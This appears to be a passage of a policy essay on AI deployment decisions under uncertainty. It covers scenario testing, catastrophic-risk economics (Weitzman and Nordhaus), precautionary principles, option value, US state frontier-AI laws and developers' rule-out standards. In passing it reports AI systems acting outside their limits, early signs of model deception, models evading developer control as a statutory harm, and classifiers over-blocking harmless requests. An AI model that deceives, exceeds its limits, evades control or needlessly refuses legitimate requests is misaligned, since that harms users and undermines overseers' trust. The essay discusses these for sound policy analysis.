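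Officials might then combine the gradual launch with the phone calls. That plan passes in all four futures, with between 180 and 3,440 wrongful refusals. But if the trial's results are accurate and the calls cost $8 million a year at full scale, the agency would save about $7 million in the first year, compared with $20 million from launching everywhere at once.

The analysts should next look for ways the new plan could fail. A change in benefit rules gives caseworkers more to learn and more questions to answer, so it could easily cause the overwork that the table lists as a separate scenario. If both happen in the second half of the year, the combined plan produces about 21,800 wrongful refusals. The caseworker's check and the phone call depend on the same staff having enough time, so overwork can weaken both safeguards at once, much as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry were all exposed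 to the same fire.

The agency could remove that dependence with a further revision that switches off the flags whenever benefit rules change and keeps them off until the software passes a test on claims decided under the new rules. Wrongful refusals in the combined future would then fall to 2,600 or fewer. A full second year of overwork would still produce 5,120, so the agency would also need to limit how many flags each caseworker handles.

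### What the test depends on

Robust decision making still depends on judgement. The agency chose the 4,000 limit, the plans, the futures and the formula. A plan that succeeds in every future in the table may fail in one that nobody included. An agency that wanted approval for its preferred plan could also compare it only with bad ones, or leave out a future in which it fails.

Analysts may make the ranges too narrow without meaning to. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. The agency should therefore test values well beyond those its staff consider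 reasonable. If caseworkers say they will catch between 40% and 60% of errors, the agency should also test a future in which they catch only 10%.

A model can also depend heavily on one doubtful input. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quote a retrospective on researcher Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of AI progress. Her estimates of company spending and the price of computing power were close. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when according to the retrospective the true figure was 200%, and that error was enough to make the whole estimate wrong. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. Running a model with very different values of its least certain input can reveal this dependence before anyone relies on the result.

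### When scenarios are good enough

An official can reasonably rely on scenarios for part of a deployment decision if a varied enough group of people wrote them. In case A, this means claimants, caseworkers and clinic staff as well as the software's provider. Kieslich and colleagues cite the concern that companies will focus on the risks they can address with the least disruption to their business. They also recommend that, when marginalised groups take part, researchers from different cultural backgrounds help design the exercise and analyse the stories, because the analysts decide which sentences count as a harm.

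Someone who didn't write the scenarios and has no stake in approval should review them. For case A, the reviewer could have the right to add one future to the table and see the result before the agency decides. This takes little work and helps guard against a selection of futures that favours approval. If the agency refuses, the official should find that informative.

The assessment should also disclose specifically what the scenarios leave out, because the general warning in the fault-tree experiments that the branches probably didn't cover everything had so little effect. An official can act on a statement such as "We wrote no scenarios about claimants who don't speak the official language, and none that extend beyond the first year."

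Assessors should not judge how likely a scenario is by how convincing it is. If the decision needs a probability, people who didn't write the scenario should estimate it, as the underwriters do in Dark Speculation.

Under these conditions, scenarios could justify starting case A in a tenth of the agency's offices. The agency can correct most mistakes at that scale, and the launch would supply data. Scenarios wouldn't justify launching everywhere because, as the table shows, much depends on facts the agency could learn first. Kieslich and colleagues intend scenario writing to supplement other assessment methods.

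Scenarios can justify caution more easily than approval. In case B, a single credible scenario may be enough to justify another test or a new safeguard. But the developer couldn't show that publishing the weights is safe by writing a hundred scenarios in which nothing terrible happens or the safeguards stop an attack, because an attacker needs only one method that the scenarios don't cover.

An assessor can estimate how far a collection of stories is from complete, but only in a limited sense. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and a method published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 uses the species seen only once. Suppose that claimants' stories mention harms 200 times in total, and that 12 of the harms appear only once. The chance that the next mention is of a harm not yet on the list is then roughly:

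12 ÷ 200 = 6%

If this figure is high, the agency should collect more stories. If it falls close to zero, similar writers given the same instructions have little left to add. The figure doesn't cover harms that none of the writers could have imagined, such as one that depends on a medical record system nobody has built yet.

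## What changes when the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible?

The break-even calculation for case B weighed the $1 trillion cost of an epidemic against $2 billion in benefits, as it would any other cost. Many lawyers, economists and philosophers think some harms call for a stricter rule because they are so large or cannot be undone. Such rules are usually versions of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to past decisions in which officials disregarded early warnings and significant damage followed. Those decisions are a good reason to look for a better rule, but the candidates give different answers in case B.

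### When a tiny probability decides the answer

An assessor can be strict about catastrophes without any special rule, just by applying expected value to the worst outcomes. Suppose someone argues that the pathogen in case B could kill everyone. At $9 million for each statistical life, 8 billion lives come to $72 quadrillion. The break-even probability is then:

$2 billion ÷ $72 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 36 million

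When the decision to release an AI system depends on whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below a very small threshold, nobody has the evidence to tell which it is. Forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten or more about much more likely events. Anyone who wants to stop the release only has to insist that the probability isn't quite zero.

The same difficulty arises with less extreme harms when an analyst doesn't know how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose she is confident that the release adds a 1% chance of an outbreak costing $1 billion. For worse outbreaks, she thinks the probability could fall by a factor of either 100 or only five with each tenfold increase in the loss.

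| Loss | Probability if 100 times rarer at each step | Expected loss | Probability if 5 times rarer at each step | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | $100,000 | 0.04% | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001% | $10,000 | 0.008% | $80 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.00000001% | $1,000 | 0.0016% | $160 million |

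If the probabilities fall quickly, she can stop after two rows and miss almost nothing. If they fall slowly, the last row adds more than all the others together, and an analyst who stopped at $100 billion would report $70 million instead of $310 million. She can't tell which pattern is right from records of past outbreaks, because they mostly cover the smaller losses. Statisticians say a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

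### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when people estimate a risk from limited data. Suppose future living standards follow a bell curve, but economists don't know its width. They must estimate it from limited observations, and the true width may be greater than their estimate. Allowing for this produces a curve that is almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails.

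Weitzman then considered how much people would sacrifice to protect themselves against each outcome. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, and in the formulas economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. As disasters in the tail get worse, they become less likely, but a little extra consumption becomes more valuable to the people living through them. Weitzman proved that, under his assumptions, the value rises faster than the probability falls. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the future, a result he called the "dismal theorem". No finite amount of data removes this result.

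Officials cannot use an infinite answer, so Weitzman capped the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, modelled on the value of a statistical life. With one value, the worst possible outcome was a 99% fall in consumption, and with a value ten times higher it was 99.9%. This made the answer finite, but it depended heavily on a cap that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman also called his estimates of the tail "unbelievably crude". They were a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

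He allowed one exception to the theorem, for cases with strong prior knowledge of a limit on the total damage. The agency in case A has such knowledge. However badly its software performs, it can't wrongly refuse more claims than people make, and the agency can add up the harm from refusing all of them. An epidemic in case B has no comparable limit short of the world's population, so the theorem is relevant only to case B.

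### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

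He also showed that a fat tail isn't enough by itself. In his simplified version, the tail has an exponent k, which is lower when the tail is fatter, and people have a degree of risk aversion α. The value that Weitzman found to be infinite is finite if:

α < k + 1

To estimate the exponent k, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a k of about 4.2 for all declines of more than 15%, and about 2.4 for those of more than 70%. With a k of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe. Weitzman had suggested a value of 2 for risk aversion.

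National histories are a doubtful guide to a global catastrophe, though. A ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but a worldwide epidemic might leave few neighbours able to help. The exponent also fell in the worst cases, where there were fewest data. *Testing the dismal theorem* instead used estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models didn't support the theorem. The third did with enough weight on the distant future, and a wider set of published estimates gave "qualified support".

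Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policies, and that a terrible outcome no policy can prevent doesn't affect the choice between policies. Assessors can use this point without settling the questions above. In case B, the developer should count only the risk that its release would add. If ten equally capable models were already free to download, withholding an eleventh would prevent little. The developers of the other ten could have reasoned the same way, but the first would have been wrong because no equally capable model was available yet.

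Nordhaus also suggests a practical test, which is to check whether the answer settles as analysts include rarer events. Suppose a building code based only on earthquakes likely to happen at least once in 100 years bans building within 100 metres of a fault. The analysts then include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes hardly matter. If it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, with no sign of settling, there is no best distance. The analyst in case B can do the same test by adding rows to her table. If the total keeps growing, she should report that the answer depends on where she stopped.

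Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which unlikely, extreme outcomes determine the whole result of an analysis, but he told analysts to watch for one and listed "robotic enslavement" among the candidates. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. The two economists agree on the simplest of these ideas, that an analyst must examine extreme outcomes before leaving them out.

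### Choosing by the worst outcome

Because the trouble comes from multiplying by unreliable probabilities, some philosophers propose leaving the probabilities out. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is absurd in daily life, since someone who followed it would refuse a vaccine with a one-in-a-million risk of death if the disease it prevented was unpleasant but never fatal.

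In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to situations in which decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could not accept the worst cases of the other options. He took these three conditions from John Rawls's work on justice. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) call Gardiner's paper seminal. They note that many writers deny there is a single precautionary principle for every purpose, but that more and more defend one limited to catastrophes.

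The developer in case B roughly meets the condition about probabilities, because its range for the added probability of an epidemic rests on weak knowledge and includes the break-even figure. That could change if a large enough trial with novices set a fairly reliable upper limit for one stage of the attack, since the developer could then no longer claim ignorance about that stage. The condition about the worst case is easily met, since almost anyone would find an epidemic that killed a million people unacceptable.

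Whether there is little to gain depends on what the developer counts as the safe option. Suppose that controlled access, in which users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, would bring $1.7 billion of the $2 billion in benefits:

| Option | Benefit | Worst outcome it could contribute to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | $2 billion | An epidemic, with no way to recall the model |
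| Offer controlled access | $1.7 billion | An epidemic, if an attacker defeats the safeguards before the developer reacts |
| Withhold the model | Nothing | Deaths that the model would have helped to prevent |

Publishing the weights gains $2 billion more than withholding the model, and that difference is hard to call small. It gains $300 million more than controlled access. Gardiner's conditions therefore give the developer a better reason to choose controlled access than to withhold the model.

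Making a model downloadable can have benefits besides money. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that people who download a model can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that its producer can't cut them off. A hospital or a small country might value that independence highly. They have it because nobody can take the model back, which is also what worries the assessor.

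Controlled access doesn't guarantee safety either. The panel describes developers' ability to mitigate misuse as "almost none" for models with public weights, and as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones. An epidemic is therefore possible under both options, and an assessor who applied maximin strictly would have no reason to prefer one to the other. To choose controlled access, she has to judge that it makes an epidemic less likely. That judgment depends on probability, which maximin ignores, though she can make it without putting a number on either option.

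Withholding a model may also lead to deaths. The panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that together with an existing care network it saved thousands from preventable blindness. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has more than 3 million users in research. These are specialised systems, so they are weak evidence that the public needs the weights of a general-purpose model that can help with pathogens. Still, if the developer had credible evidence that its model would speed up a vaccine for a disease that kills thousands a year, it could no longer say that releasing the weights had little benefit over withholding them. Maximin wouldn't apply to that choice, and the developer would have to weigh the lives that release might save against the lives it might endanger.

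Some critics reject the search for a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better. Case B partly supports this criticism, because the principle's conditions favoured one option over another only after the developer had added controlled access as an option and compared probabilities. The conditions work better as questions for an assessor than as a formula.

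### Imagined catastrophes and paralysis

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, then every action is forbidden, because a critic can always imagine a catastrophe that might follow. For example, publishing a model's weights might lead to an epidemic, but withholding them might drive a frustrated engineer to a hostile state, where he builds something worse. Such a principle would forbid both options and so give the developer no help in choosing between them.

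Gardiner's answer is to consider only realistic outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm and not a "far-fetched fantasy". This requirement works much like the credible-evidence tests in environmental law, and it excludes the case of the frustrated engineer. But deciding which outcomes are realistic means judging likelihood again, if only roughly.

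Sunstein's objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on far-fetched scenarios. Often every option carries real risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids them all, including doing nothing. In case A, a claimant wrongly refused by the software may stop buying her medicine. If the agency has no software and takes three months to decide each claim, other claimants may stop buying theirs. An official who must avoid any serious risk can therefore neither launch the software nor leave things as they are.

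A principle limited to catastrophes avoids this problem when only one option could lead to catastrophe. On the figures in case B, a few months' delay would do far less harm than an epidemic. Any of the developer's customers who disagree should have to meet the same standard of evidence as the people who fear an attack. An assessor who demands proof of the epidemic but accepts any story about lost cures, or the reverse, has decided the answer in advance.

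### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. Under one, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators give special attention to risks with an extreme worst case, even if it is unlikely or nobody can reliably estimate its probability. They may pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they pay more for insurance than their expected loss. How large the margin should be depends on what it costs, what harm it would prevent, and what new risks it creates.

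*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two possible reasons for paying more than the expected loss to avoid a harm. One is dislike of ambiguity, which applies when people don't know the probabilities. The other is dislike of risk, which leads people to give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities exactly. The article argues that dislike of risk is the better foundation for precaution.

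The choice between them matters in case B. Suppose trials established that the release would add 0.1% to the probability of an epidemic. The expected loss would be $1 billion, half of the $2 billion benefit. A developer that worried only about ambiguity would then have no reason to withhold the model. One that gave the epidemic three times its ordinary weight would count the loss as $3 billion and withhold it. The evidence doesn't establish that three is the right multiplier. The people who would bear the loss have a strong claim to help choose it, and a developer that applies a multiplier should at least publish it.

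Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle holds that when a decision would permanently close off options and more information is on the way, it can be worth giving something up to keep those options open. Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that the past can't be changed, so the principle needs a threshold for how large the loss must be. It applies most clearly when the decision-maker could learn something useful before taking the irreversible step.

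### The value of waiting

Two 1974 papers explained why paying to avoid an irreversible decision makes sense even for someone who is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A person who goes ahead loses the chance to act on what she would have learned by waiting. The value of that chance, called option value, counts against going ahead.

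Suppose that deploying a system earns 10 in each of two periods if the system is safe, and causes a permanent loss of 100 if it isn't. The probability that it is harmful is 10%. If the developer waits for one period, it learns the truth and then deploys only a safe system:

deploy now: (90% × 20) − (10% × 100) = 8

wait, then decide: (90% × 10) + (10% × 0) = 9

An assessor who compared deploying now only with never deploying would approve deployment, since 8 is more than 0, and would miss the better option of waiting. If the probability of harm were 5%, deploying now would be worth 14 and waiting 9.5, so the developer shouldn't wait. The two options are worth the same when the probability is about 9%.

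This result depends on the loss being permanent. If the developer could withdraw a harmful system early enough to keep the loss to 20, deploying now at a 10% probability of harm would be worth 16, far more than waiting. Developers can withdraw a model if they control access to it, but not once they have published the weights. Even then, withdrawing a model won't end an epidemic that has already started.

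The calculation also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the developer learned nothing in the first period, deploying in the second would be worth:

(90% × 10) − (10% × 100) = −1

Imperfect tests fall in between. Suppose a test never condemns a safe system but catches only 80% of harmful ones. Waiting for its result is then worth 7, less than deploying now. Waiting is better in this example only if the test catches more than 90% of harmful systems, and few tests of AI could be relied on to do that. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore explain what people will learn during it. A trial with novices is a good answer in case B, but "more time for reflection" isn't.

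Sometimes people can learn about a system's effects only by using it. The agency in case A could begin with a tenth of its offices, as in the plan it tested against several futures. In the same example, a launch at a tenth of full scale in the first period earns 1 if the system is safe and loses 10 if it isn't, and the agency expands only if nothing goes wrong. At a 10% probability of harm, this staged launch is worth 8.9, almost as much as waiting for a perfect test. But this works only if the harm is proportional to the scale of the launch. A developer can't limit a release of model weights in this way, because the first people to download them can pass them on.

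Option value doesn't automatically favour caution, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies before a useful system is released can't benefit from it. The assessor can account for this by raising the value of the first period. If that period were worth 20 instead of 10 because the system would save lives immediately, deploying now would be worth 17 and waiting would still be worth 9.

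### The dispute over acting before the evidence

Waiting for evidence can be a cautious policy or a permissive one. A developer that waits usually holds its system back, but a government that waits usually leaves developers free to deploy while researchers collect data. Much of the argument about AI regulation is over which kind of waiting the evidence calls for.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that governments should prepare for rare, society-wide harms from AI as they do in public health and finance. He doubts that the market will prepare for them, because companies don't bear the full loss when harms are spread across society. In the option-value example, at a 10% probability of harm, waiting was worth 9 to society and deploying now was worth 8. If the developer bore only half of the loss, deploying now would be worth 13 to it, so it would deploy,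 and that would be the right choice for its own interests. This is a good reason for outsiders to check such decisions, though it leaves open how likely the harm is.

Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma". One study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, by the time a regulator received the results of a one-year study, the latest systems could complete tasks about three to eight times as long as the systems studied could.

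The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it did not call for early regulation, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. It described the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable" and listed better tests, methods for examining the inside of models, and monitoring after release as ways to address it. The call for early regulation came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, went some way in the same direction when he said, in Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but no assessor could give that guarantee for biotechnology either, so a regulator who required it would have to stop far more than AI.

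*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) goes further than the panel. It accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Slow, diffuse or unprecedented harms will always have less evidence than familiar ones. The paper also points out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. This history justifies suspicion of companies that demand proof while controlling most of the data. It can't show that a particular warning about AI is correct, because people have also raised alarms about technologies that turned out to be safe.

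Casper and colleagues mainly propose that the first AI regulations should produce evidence, through duties such as registering models, allowing independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend the evidence-based approach that Casper and colleagues worry about, but reach much the same conclusion. They argue that policy should follow evidence and also speed up its production, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

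Option value explains why the two sides can agree on this much. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden, governments can repeal it, and it gives them better information for the next decision. That makes it attractive even to someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. They disagree about restrictions, such as a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, which governments would have to adopt before most of the evidence existed.

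Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), oppose most restrictions of that kind. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly however fast the models improve, and they think this leaves time to respond. They recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from an attack or accident whatever its source. They think trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make things worse by concentrating power and leaving society dependent on a small number of points of failure. That concentration might itself be hard to reverse, so option value can count against restrictions as well as for them.

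*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial that appeared in The Korea Times in October 2026, applies similar reasoning to recent incidents in which AI systems acted outside their limits. It attributes them more to weak oversight and engineering flaws than to mysterious new abilities, and recommends disclosure, clearer liability and stronger defences for infrastructure. Bengio reads the recent evidence differently. In February, he told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", including early signs of deception and of models recognising their situation. Both accounts can be true, since a model can show a worrying new behaviour and cause harm only because somebody configured a test badly. But the editorial's explanation is less reassuring than it suggests, because an engineering flaw that is easy to fix afterwards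 can still cause an irreversible loss.

Resilience has a clear advantage when probabilities are unknown, because people can judge a defence by how much damage it would prevent. If better disease monitoring and faster vaccine production cut the loss from an epidemic in case B from $1 trillion to $250 billion, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. The same defences would also help against natural epidemics. However, the developer can't build a public health system, and governments would need years to do so, during which attackers would have access to any published weights. The developer could offer controlled access now, run the trial with novices, and publish later if the trial and the new defences justified it. If the weights turned out to be safe, the delay would have cost some part of the $300 million difference between the two kinds of release, and some users would have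 gone without the independence they wanted.

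## What do laws and developers do when a catastrophe cannot be ruled out?

The developer in case B could accept every argument for controlled access and still publish the weights, unless a law or its own rules stopped it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. These laws require developers to assess the risks and publish what they are doing about them, but none now forbids a release on the grounds that the assessment was inconclusive. Some developers' own policies are stricter in one respect, because they treat a dangerous capability as present until tests rule it out.

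### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same definition.

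The laws' threshold of 50 deaths is low by the standards of research on catastrophes. The experts in the MIT Delphi study considered events with more than a million deaths, over 20,000 times as many. The laws are also stricter about deaths than about property, because 50 deaths at $9 million per statistical life come to $450 million, which is below their threshold for property damage.

The other conditions exclude more than the numerical thresholds do. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the wrongful refusals in case A would never count, however many years they went on. A fault that stopped a country's wages and pensions for two weeks would probably not count either, even if it caused tens of billions in losses, because a model that makes mistakes isn't doing any of the three things on the list. The attack in case B is clearly on the list, but the laws exclude information that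 people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, so the developer could argue that its model only repeats textbooks. That argument is weak if the novice needs someone to tell him why his last attempt failed.

The laws place the heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews all of this when deciding whether to deploy. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The laws don't prescribe a method for these assessments or require companies to estimate a probability.

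| Law | In force | Threshold | Assessment | Does an inconclusive result prevent release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Under the developer's own framework, with a published summary | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025 version) | Repealed in 2026 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Tests for an "unreasonable risk" under a written protocol | Only if the risk is unreasonable |
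| New York, RAISE Act (current version) | January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | No |

A developer can therefore report truthfully that it doesn't know whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, and release the model the same day. New York bars large developers from releasing a model there until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not whether the model is safe.

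Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audit covers compliance, so if a developer's framework permits a release while an important question is open, the auditor can confirm only that the developer followed its framework. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, under which a company must disclose its risks and buyers judge them.

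The laws make a developer's promises partly enforceable, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If the framework in case B included the promise "we will not publish weights until we have excluded serious help to novices", publishing them before then would be a violation. But $1 million is only 0.05% of the $2 billion that the release would bring in. The developer could also change the framework first, since the laws require only that it publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

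It may also matter which document contains the promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company meets California's law and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. It is unclear whether a regulator could enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

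### The prohibition New York dropped

The New York legislature's original bill, published on the State Senate's page *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, as well as a court order against the developer. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amended version without the prohibition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

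Even the original prohibition might not have stopped the release in case B. It didn't define an unreasonable risk, and uncertainty alone didn't make a risk unreasonable, so the attorney general would have had to argue that a probability between 0.02% and 2% was unreasonable. The bill also attributed harm caused by an attacker to the developer only if the attack was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of the developer's actions. It is hard to call an attack with a probability of 0.2% probable, though it is foreseeable.

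### The rule-out standard

Under an ordinary rule, a developer adds safeguards only if tests show that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. A rule-out standard also requires safeguards if the tests are inconclusive.

A rule-out standard shifts the burden of proof from people who want safeguards to the developer, which must show that its model isn't dangerous if it wants to do without safeguards. This is fair, because the developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests. But when the standard is part of a company's own policy, the company also decides whether it has met the burden.

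A rule-out standard only determines what the developer should assume about the model. The rest of the policy determines what the developer does next, which is usually to release the model with stronger safeguards. A drug manufacturer faces a heavier burden, since it can't sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe enough. The EU Code of Practice is closer to the rule for drugs, because its signatories may proceed only if they find the remaining risk acceptable.

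No test can exclude every possible effect, so before testing, the developer has to decide how large an effect it needs to exclude and how confident it needs to be.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "safe"

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, shows how hard this is. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

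Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with AI preventing most of the successes or nearly tripling them.

More people succeeded at individual tasks. Pooling those results, the researchers estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose the developer in case B had decided to add safeguards if its model at least doubled a novice's chance of success at such a task. The interval includes values below and above 2, so the trial neither shows nor excludes a doubling. The developer would therefore add nothing under an ordinary rule but would have to add the safeguards under a rule-out standard.

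A larger trial would help, but it would need about 900 people, six times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate. This assumes that AI makes no difference and that 6.6% of novices complete the core sequence with or without it. The original trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results appeared.

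The result still suggests that a model's high scores on biology tests don't automatically lead to success in the laboratory, which weakens the case for assuming the worst from scores alone. But a developer that presented the result as proof of safety would be misusing it, and might break the state laws' ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

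Anthropic applied a rule-out standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time set "capability thresholds" and required stronger protections for any model that reached one, or that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons of mass destruction.

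Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tasks, including some on acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that had improved less, did not come close to the threshold.

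So Anthropic released Opus 4 with the protections while it continued to test whether they were necessary. Separate AI models checked users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and blocked a narrow class of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding ways around these checks and exempted some vetted users from them. It used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One of them limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights, which are a very large file. Anthropic also had to rule out that the model needed the next level of protection, ASL-4, and said it had done so.

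The checks required extra computing, which Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls "moderate", and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Checks like these can block far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a week, ten of these are serious attempts to make a weapon, and the checks wrongly block one harmless conversation in 10,000. They would block about 10,000 harmless conversations a week to stop at most ten dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the ten could lead to an epidemic, but outsiders can't judge unless the developer publishes the real numbers.

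OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's test for "High" capability in biology was whether a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could, but it treated the system as High anyway and released it with stronger safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and continuous monitoring. OpenAI had set out these safeguards in June, as its models approached the threshold. Here too, the system would have refused some biologists' legitimate questions.

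### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, meant it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capability, the level above High. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

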